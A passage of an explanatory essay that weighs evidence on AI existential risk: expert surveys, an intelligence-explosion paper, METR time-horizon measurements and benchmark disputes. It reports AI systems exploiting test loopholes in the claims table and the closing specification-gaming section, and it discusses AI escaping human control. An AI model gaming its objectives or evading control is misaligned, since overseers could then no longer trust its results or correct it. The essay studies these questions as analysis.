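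In the best-known question, respondents estimated how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The median answer was 10% and the mean 18%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The wording includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power, so newspapers are wrong to report the figure as the chance that everyone dies.

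Nine out of ten people invited didn't respond, which would inflate the result if worried researchers were more likely to take part. If researchers who would have answered 10% or more were twice as likely to respond as the others, the 51% among respondents would correspond to only about 34% of everyone invited. If they were half as likely to respond, the true share would be about 68%. The 2023 survey team found that most of the groups it compared had responded at similar rates, but that comparison can't show what the people who didn't respond think about extinction.

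The answers also depend too heavily on the wording to be treated as measurements. AI Impacts asked when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers as a group gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. But when AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the 50% date was 2098. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together, but they are 56 years apart, and according to Portfolio, AI Impacts doesn't know why.

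The respondents don't agree on what to do, either. Asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. They agree more about safety research, which 72% wanted to expand. Asked about dangers in the next thirty years, 83% found false information, such as deepfakes, substantially or extremely worrying, and 46% felt the same about powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. But someone can think a catastrophe has a 10% chance and still have a main concern that is already happening.

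### What a median of 10% tells us

The median answer in the AI Impacts survey doesn't represent a shared view, since nearly half of the respondents gave less than 10% and a quarter gave 25% or more. A median is the middle answer, so it doesn't show how much respondents agree. If five of eleven researchers say 0%, one says 10% and five say 90%, the median is 10%, just as it would be if all eleven had said 10%.

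The rise in the median from 5% to 10% between the two surveys may reflect only a small change in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from one round number to the next when only a few people in the middle change their minds. AI Impacts' *FAQ* also mentions that one of the four versions of the question already had a median of 10% in 2023.

Even if all experts put the risk at 10%, they would be agreeing in opinion. Opinions are good evidence when people form them with a method that works, as when several doctors read the same X-ray, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method of calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe. In September 2026, Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "seems not an unreasonable estimate" but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as International Business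 Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports. The researchers who ran the 2023 survey wrote that experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth", according to Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*.

Repeating an opinion doesn't make it stronger evidence. Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question and, as his title states, they put the risk at 10%. He thinks their answers probably reflect their training data, which include published expert polls. Researchers read those polls too, so a respondent who answers 10% may partly be repeating earlier respondents.

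The surveys show that many people who publish at the leading conferences take the danger seriously, even allowing for the low response rate. A critic who says that only outsiders and cranks believe in it is therefore wrong. A risk proponent who says "AI researchers have found a 10% chance of extinction" is also wrong, because the surveys record researchers' opinions, not research findings.

### Other panels

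Other surveys ask about different things, and their numbers aren't interchangeable.

An AAAI panel in 2009 was sceptical about an intelligence explosion. In 2025, the AAAI published a survey as part of its presidential panel on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). Critics can cite this against confident predictions that AGI is close. But the question covered only one way of reaching AGI, and respondents answered it before any of today's leading systems existed. It also didn't cover how dangerous AGI would be if developers reached it some other way.

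The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026 from AI scientists, industry figures, economists and policy researchers, and from superforecasters, who have done unusually well in forecasting contests. It defines AGI as achieved only if a commercial system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100 and, if it does, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

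The institute asked how likely it is that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so the answers are forecasts of the panel's future opinion. Commenters on *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier announcement of the panel, complained that the institute had reported another such result, 23%, as if it were the probability of rapid AI progress. The institute accepted this and changed its wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panelists to judge that progress has been rapid.

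Under a looser definition, AGI may already exist rather than arrive in 2050. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of these, 22.3% said that such a system already exists, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The sample is too small for the exact share to mean much, but people who disagree about whether AGI is decades away can clearly be disagreeing about what the term means.

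"Catastrophe" can also mean different things. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in three rounds. The study used the Delphi method, in which people rate the risks anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their ratings, as IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains. The experts estimated that, if nothing changes, 18 of the 24 risks each have a more than 10% chance of ending in catastrophe by 2030. But the study counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, and a single severe hurricane can cost that much. So a proponent who cites this study as evidence of a 10% chance of extinction has misread it.

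### Why the experts disagree

If specialists disagree because some of them don't know the evidence, the question might be more settled than the surveys suggest. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) examined this possibility in a survey of AI experts. It found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew these ideas least were also the least worried. The experts tended to fall into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent people may not be able to control.

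Risk proponents can take this to mean that the critics haven't done the reading, and some surely haven't. But people who find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it, while those who find it silly stop early. A survey taken at one time can't separate the effect of reading from the effect of choosing what to read. Separating them would require giving sceptical researchers the best arguments and seeing how many change their minds. Few participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament changed their minds.

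Ignorance also can't explain the disagreement among leading experts. LeCun knows the arguments about AI risk well and has publicly disputed them for years. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that the extinction claim isn't falsifiable, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Someone who has read the arguments and finds them untestable is judging the evidence differently, as we would expect on an open question.

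### The September 2026 paper

The strongest recent sign of agreement among senior researchers is a paper that more than 20 people signed in September 2026. It argues that AI systems are taking over the work of AI research, and that this could compress years of progress into months or less. The signatories include Turing Award winners Hinton and Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. The research organisation GovAI summarises the paper in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*

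The argument rests on a feedback loop. A few thousand people now do research on the most advanced AI systems. Companies can copy an AI system and run the copies side by side, so fully automating this research could add the equivalent of millions of researchers, who would help build better systems. Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, *r*. Each gain in research capacity leads to a larger one if *r* is greater than 1 and a smaller one if it is less than 1. Thorstad, who argues that good ideas become harder to find, disagrees with his opponents mainly about these returns, which researchers can try to measure.

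Dong Jing gives the figures in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Historical data from three areas of AI research put *r* at about 1.2 to 1.9. If companies fully automate the research and *r* stays in that range, progress could be ten times faster within about a year and a half. Both conditions are uncertain. The historical data come from research that people did, and returns may fall as the easier improvements run out.

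The authors recognise this and call the evidence preliminary. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports their warning that limited hardware, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion. They signed in a personal capacity, so the paper doesn't commit their employers. One of the dangers they describe is that very powerful systems might permanently escape human control, but they don't claim to know that it will happen.

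Some of the most respected people in the field now advise governments to prepare for the kind of explosion that the AAAI's 2009 panel doubted, so expert opinion has clearly moved. But these experts chose to sign a text and are not a sample of the field. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* points out that LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, took no part. The claim that an explosion could happen also requires much less evidence than the claim that it will.

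The paper does matter for people who dismiss the danger as impossible, because they would be denying a finding if specialists agreed that it can't be ruled out. The International AI Safety Report, the surveys and the September paper suggest that specialists do agree, since all of them treat the danger as a real possibility. But some specialists consider a catastrophic loss of control implausible, and none of these surveys asked directly whether anyone has ruled it out. A critic can call the danger very unlikely without contradicting anything researchers have established, but would be wrong to say that scientists have shown it can't happen.

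### Who are the specialists?

Under Hansson's definition, specialists have to judge whether a claim is reliable, but no single speciality covers the question of whether AI will cause human extinction. Machine learning researchers know how developers train AI systems and what limits those systems, but most have never studied how a technology might cause a society to collapse. Safety researchers have studied the proposed ways AI could cause a catastrophe most closely, but many chose the field because they already found the danger plausible. Superforecasters have a good record on questions that resolve within months or a few years, but that record is weak evidence about how well they can predict a unique event. Social scientists know how governments and companies respond to warnings, but may know little about AI systems.

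The question is easier to answer in parts. In one route to extinction that risk proponents describe, an AI system designs a virus and persuades somebody to release it. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that such a design would more likely fail, because the ingredients have to come together in the right order and under the right conditions. Otherwise, he added, designing drugs would be very easy. Virologists are better judges of this step than computer scientists responding to a survey. Security engineers are the people to ask whether a company would notice that its system was misbehaving. Specialists can therefore settle several parts of the question while the whole remains open.

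### Evidence from companies with a stake

Much of the evidence comes from the companies that build the systems. The September paper relies on Anthropic's report that its AI systems completed 26% of the company's internal research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. Outsiders can't easily check such figures, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers have incentives to withhold important information.

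A company may want to avoid regulation, but it may also want to impress investors by exaggerating its systems' abilities. Its employees may warn of danger because they have seen something alarming, or because they believe their own work is important. In a series of interviews with current and former AI company employees, described by SMARTmania, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. The organisers, who campaign on AI risk, found the participants largely through their own contacts and admit that the sample isn't representative.

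Leaving out company researchers doesn't solve the problem. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts probably reached too few of them, because their employers publish less and less at the conferences it sampled from. The people who know the newest systems best have a financial interest in them, and many independent researchers know those systems only from outside. A company's claim therefore deserves more trust once outsiders have repeated the test or inspected the records. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let independent evaluators examine their models, which should make more such checks possible.

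### Eight claims

The table below uses the evidence to rate eight claims from the debate. A claim is established if specialists have good evidence for it and broadly agree. It is contested if they have relevant evidence but draw opposite conclusions, and open if nobody has evidence that could decide it. No scientific body has rated the claims this way, so the ratings are a judgement as of October 2026.

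| Claim | Status | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| People already use AI for fraud and cyberattacks | Established | Bengio and colleagues describe documented cases |
| AI systems sometimes exploit loopholes in tests | Established | Researchers have observed this repeatedly |
| The AI systems of 2025 could not permanently escape human control | Established | They failed at long tasks and at key steps needed to copy themselves and survive |
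| AI will outperform people at every task by 2050 | Contested | The 50% date in the AI Impacts survey was 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations |
| Fully automated AI research would cause an intelligence explosion | Contested | Estimates of returns to research support it, while hardware limits and Thorstad's evidence of declining productivity count against it |
| More capable AI systems will tend to work against their makers' intentions | Contested | Researchers have seen such behaviour in laboratories but disagree about what it implies for future systems |
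| People would notice a dangerous AI system in time to stop it | Open | Nobody can yet test this on a system capable of taking control |
| AI will, or will not, cause human extinction | Open | Experts' estimates run from 0% to almost 100%, and they have no agreed method |

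## Capability trends: what is established and who departs from it

Researchers can measure what AI systems do now and compare it with what the systems did a year ago. Risk proponents cite the results as a sign that dangerous abilities are close, while many critics call the tests misleading. Some of the results are solid enough that rejecting them could be denialism, but people can also claim much more than the results support.

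### METR's time horizon

The most debated measurement is the 50% time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) proposed it because it is hard to know what a score of 70% on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) means for practical work. They measure a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% success rate. This is different from how long the model can work alone, since AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

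To find human times, METR pays software engineers, machine learning specialists and security specialists to do the tasks. An AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits this curve to the model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon (the value of *t* at which *p* is one half), and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, *h* is about 12 hours and *β* is about 0.6. On this curve, its chance of success is 81% on a one-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task. Its 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes, so it still fails many tasks that take a person an afternoon.

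In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on a larger set of tasks. These are some of them:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
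| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. These rates depend partly on the choice of tasks. With its older task set, METR estimated a doubling time of 109 days since 2024.

METR corrected the estimates in March, after finding that a term in its fitting procedure had made all the curves slightly too shallow. Removing the term lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In a post explaining the correction, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and listed reasons to doubt that figure too. No task in the set takes a person more than 30 hours. Of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. About one in five such estimates is probably wrong by a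 factor of more than four, and the longest estimates are likely to be too high.

Other reasonable choices lower the result for Opus 4.6 considerably. Correcting for errors in the task lengths reduces it to about 7 hours 38 minutes. Leaving out the tasks METR has made public, which a developer could have trained on, reduces it to 7 hours 11 minutes. With both changes it is 5 hours 20 minutes, the same as the January estimate for the model before it. We can't rely on the chart to rank two neighbouring models.

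The long-run growth is much harder to explain away. Even 5 hours 20 minutes is about ninety times GPT-4's horizon three years earlier, and no correction METR tried changes the estimate by close to that factor. So it is established that AI systems can complete far longer software tasks than they could in 2023, though the exact pace of growth is not.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), Fithian found a subtler problem with the pace of growth. He dropped the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks that take a person two minutes are almost as hard for AI models as tasks that take thirty. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet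 came from crossing this easy range. But the growth from one hour to twelve, in the year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, happened above it. That is a doubling about every 97 days, although the rate is rough because it is based on two noisy points.

METR soon ran out of hard tasks. In April, Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. In May, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR also writes there that it has seen no evidence of the exponential growth slowing.

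Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements on 20 November, adding much longer tasks and some whose results a program can't score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, though the designs had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for the newest models. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

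### Other tests, same direction

A claim about AI in general needs more evidence than one organisation's set of software tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses a statistical model to estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each AI model. By Epoch's figures, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch puts the recent pace at 14 points a year. OpenAI's own version of the index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT.

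We can compare this with METR's trend using a rule of thumb mentioned in Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which equates five points on Epoch's index with one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 130 days, almost exactly METR's rate since 2023. The match is weaker evidence than it seems because the rule comes from the same models that METR tested, but the two trends are at least consistent.

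Results on particular benchmarks have changed faster. When Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. The Chinese site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and that Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer separate the best models. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and the later score is for a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems instead of the original 50. But faulty problems couldn't plausibly account for a rise this large.

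ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small interactive games whose rules players must work out by trial and error. People can solve all of them. The best AI model scored 0.5% when the foundation released the test in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. In September, the foundation published two results for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, and says it isn't claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence. A proponent who quotes 99.9% without mentioning the harness is choosing the more impressive number, and a critic who dismisses the result because of the harness overlooks the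 rise from 0.5% to 62.7%.

### "Deep learning is hitting a wall"

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, in the magazine *Nautilus* in March 2022. Deep learning, the method behind all the models above, trains large artificial neural networks. Many researchers then expected that simply making the networks larger would eventually produce general intelligence. Marcus thought this approach might already be reaching diminishing returns, and that the measures that improved with size did not capture real comprehension. He wanted researchers to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules and symbols, as ordinary computer programs do.

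This was a fair position in 2022. The models of the time made elementary mistakes, and nobody had shown that increasing model size alone would fix them. Marcus was offering a reasoned hypothesis about the limits of a method, on a question the evidence hadn't settled.

In May 2026, Marcus published *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in response to people alarmed by METR's result for Mythos. He now interprets the 2022 essay narrowly, as being about "the limits of pure scaling". He accepts that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code is a real advance and that Mythos is "awfully good at coding relative to its predecessors". He attributes much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and programs that check a model's work, and he sees this as confirmation that symbolic methods were needed.

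His explanation may be partly right. Nobody has cleanly separated how much of the progress came from larger networks, new training methods and better tools. But the new systems still have deep neural networks at their centre, so the essay's title has held up much worse than its argument. Repeating the title in late 2026 to suggest that AI has stopped improving would mean ignoring METR's measurements, Epoch's index and several benchmarks where scores rose from almost zero to almost full marks. That would be neglect of refuting information in Hansson's sense. Marcus doesn't do this, since he discusses the new results and disputes what follows from them.

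His main objection to METR's chart is that 50% success is a low bar for models whose biggest weakness is unreliability. He is right that METR has no data for 95% or 99%. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and that one broken task could distort the result. But a stricter bar mostly shortens the measured horizons without slowing their growth. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and Naam puts the 80% horizon of Mythos at four hours, compared with a few seconds for the best models of early 2020.

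### Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking*

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* in June 2025. They used four puzzles, whose difficulty they could increase step by step, to test models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but beyond a certain level of difficulty the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Close to that level, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had room to continue. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

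Many readers took the paper as proof that AI models can't reason. The first widely read reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen wrote partly as a joke, with an AI model as co-author. But it made a serious point about River Crossing, another of the puzzles, in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet Apple's researchers had counted models as failing when they didn't solve it. Lawsen also pointed out that solving the Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so a model that has to print all 32,767 moves for fifteen disks runs out of space. When he asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, models could write it.

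Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then repeated the experiments (*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, 2025). Once the researchers used only solvable versions of River Crossing, the models easily solved it with more than a hundred pairs. They still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, which takes only 255 moves, so a lack of output space could not be the whole explanation.

"The Illusion of Thinking" was a reasonable experiment with one serious flaw, which was that some of its puzzles were impossible to solve. The paper acknowledged that such puzzles represent only a narrow part of reasoning. Its finding that the reasoning models of mid-2025 were bad at carrying out long, exact procedures without tools survived the replies. A writer who cites it today as proof that AI systems can't solve hard problems is using a test from before the FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 results,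 and leaving out the impossible puzzles.

### From tests to real work

Critics have better arguments when they ask how much the tests reveal about ordinary work. Some benchmarks are faulty. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, was for years the standard test of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the test's problems that models often failed. At least 59% of them, or about one in six problems in the whole set, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Faulty checks lower the scores and prior exposure raises them, so the scores are hard to interpret, and rejecting them is good judgement rather than denial.

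METR's staff acknowledge a different weakness in its tasks, which are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. Most jobs depend on other people, half-remembered conversations and unwritten goals. METR likens its human completion times to those of a new hire who doesn't know the project. One of the measure's main authors thinks many people overstate its precision and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support (METR, 2026).

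Nathan Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*. He objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic and its sample of human workers is small and biased, and he concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace most office workers or endanger humanity. He is largely right about those two questions, which nobody can answer from a chart of software tasks. But he also finds it hard to say what of substance the benchmark does show, and that goes too far, because a model that completes a 12-hour programming task half the time can do something that GPT-4 couldn't, however artificial the task is.

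AI companies have begun to publish data about real work, which makes the gap measurable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often the company's agents completed research tasks for its staff without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

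Naam calculates from such data that models are 80% reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart and Epoch's index are 33 and 41 times as long. He also argues that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

Whether the agents' time horizon grew slowly depends on the success rate we choose. Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's two groups of tasks gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon hardly changed, going from about 13 minutes to 16. Apparently the agents got much better at long tasks but remained unreliable on short ones. This calculation is rough because it relies on two groups of tasks, and the 80% figures lie far outside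 the range of task lengths it uses. OpenAI's staff may also have given the agents different work as they improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Even so, Naam and his opponents could both be describing the same data correctly.

AI's gains shrink further from the laboratory. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise correspondingly (reported by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). Writing code is only one step in making software that people want, so speeding it up moves the delay to other steps. This evidence supports doubts that higher test scores will soon transform the economy.

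Biology provides the most careful test of the gap. AI models score well on written tests of laboratory knowledge, which has led to concern that they could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks were harmless, but together they represented the steps needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group completed the main sequence of tasks, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the primary endpoint. The difference was not statistically significant.

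A critic can fairly cite this trial against the claim that written test scores prove a model makes novices dangerous, but it doesn't prove that AI gives no help. Those percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, too few to reveal a moderate effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of five individual tasks, and a later analysis of the pooled results estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence about novices using models from mid-2025, but not about experts or today's models. Researchers don't appear to have published a comparable trial with the models of 2026.

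### Extending the trend to a month of work

Risk proponents often extend METR's trend line into the future to estimate when models will complete tasks that take a person a working month, about 167 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February 2026. A working month is roughly 13.9 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about 3.8 times. At METR's rate since 2024, one doubling every 89 days, this would take about 11 months. At the rate since 2019, one every 196 days, it would take about two years.

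The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends on the starting point as well as the rate:

| Starting point for Claude Opus 4.6 | Doublings needed | At 89 days each | At 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, 50% success | 3.8 | 11 months | 2.0 years |
| 7 h 38 min, 50% success, corrected for errors in task length | 4.5 | 13 months | 2.4 years |
| 70 minutes, 80% success | 7.2 | 21 months | 3.9 years |

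These answers all come from the same measurements, but they range from January 2027 to around the end of 2029. Each assumes that growth continues at a constant rate, even on tasks far longer than any METR had used to estimate that rate. The past growth is a finding, because researchers observed it and others can check their data. The forecast that it will continue is a reasonable hypothesis, since the growth has lasted for years, but a person can doubt it without denying the finding. Reaching a one-month time horizon would mean only that models complete well-specified, month-long software tasks at the stated success rate. METR explicitly rejects the inference that a long time horizon implies the automation of all jobs.

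Growth could also be faster than in the past if AI systems speed up AI research. METR examined this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with unusual access to the company's internal information. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that AI use in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration.

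The evidence that progress sped up is better than the evidence about why. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with other companies, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the change. So it is unclear how much of the acceleration came from AI, and outsiders can't settle the question while the best evidence is secret.

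Mowshowitz, a prominent risk proponent, writes that "a naive extrapolation" puts AI systems less than a year away from fully improving themselves, with no clear bottlenecks. He also regrets that Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks, which is a good reason for readers not to assume there are none. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, he gives less than a 50% chance to a superintelligence that can fully automate AI research in 2027, and worries that others now treat it as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. His forecast is a hypothesis, though he states it in alarming terms. If he had presented the naive extrapolation as METR's finding, he would have claimed more than the measurements support.

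### How earlier forecasts fared

Past forecasts give us some idea of how far to trust new ones. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario with detailed predictions of how AI might reach superintelligence within a few years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which the project published in early 2026, compared the predictions for 2025 with what happened. It found that the quantities forecast had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

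People have graded *AI 2027* in contradictory ways because they use different measures. Mowshowitz considers METR's finding about the speed of research inside Anthropic to be several months ahead of the scenario, whereas Naam calculates that the tasks agents reliably complete are less than a hundredth as long as the original scenario projected. Supporters and critics can each make the scenario look prophetic or absurd by choosing the measure, so a fair grade has to include both.

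Other forecasters have been too cautious. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a range of 15 to 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged this forecast much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. She warned readers not to take that number literally, since its interval then ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Her correction counts in her favour, but it is a little odd to declare a December forecast wrong in March when the measurement was consistent with a horizon of little more than five hours.

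Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. He had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. Greenblatt (2025) acknowledged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that this hadn't happened and that progress was only somewhat faster than before. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

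Larger groups of forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the subject experts gave 8.6%. AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached it in July 2025. In a 2026 report on the future of AI research, the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its later panel is also substantially underestimating progress.

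Critics who expect benchmark progress to stop soon should take this record seriously, because people with the same expectation have repeatedly been wrong. Proponents can't conclude from it that forecasters also underestimate the chance of a catastrophe, because the forecasters' errors were about test scores. Both sides need to count their own past failures, which are the main evidence we have of how well a forecasting method works. Mowshowitz disagrees, writing that "past predictive failures are not what is important", since what matters is what happens next.

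## Specification gaming: what is established and who departs from it

Specification gaming is researchers' term for when an AI system satisfies its objective as written but defeats its makers' purpose. They also call it reward hacking if the objective is a training reward or a test score. Risk proponents often cite this behavior as evidence from existing systems that AI may act against its makers' wishes.

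People who cite specification gaming may be making any of four claims: that it occurs, that it persists in the most capable models, that it shows intent, or that it points to a future loss of control. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others, so whether a charge of denialism is fair may depend on which claim a person rejects.

### Why proxies fail

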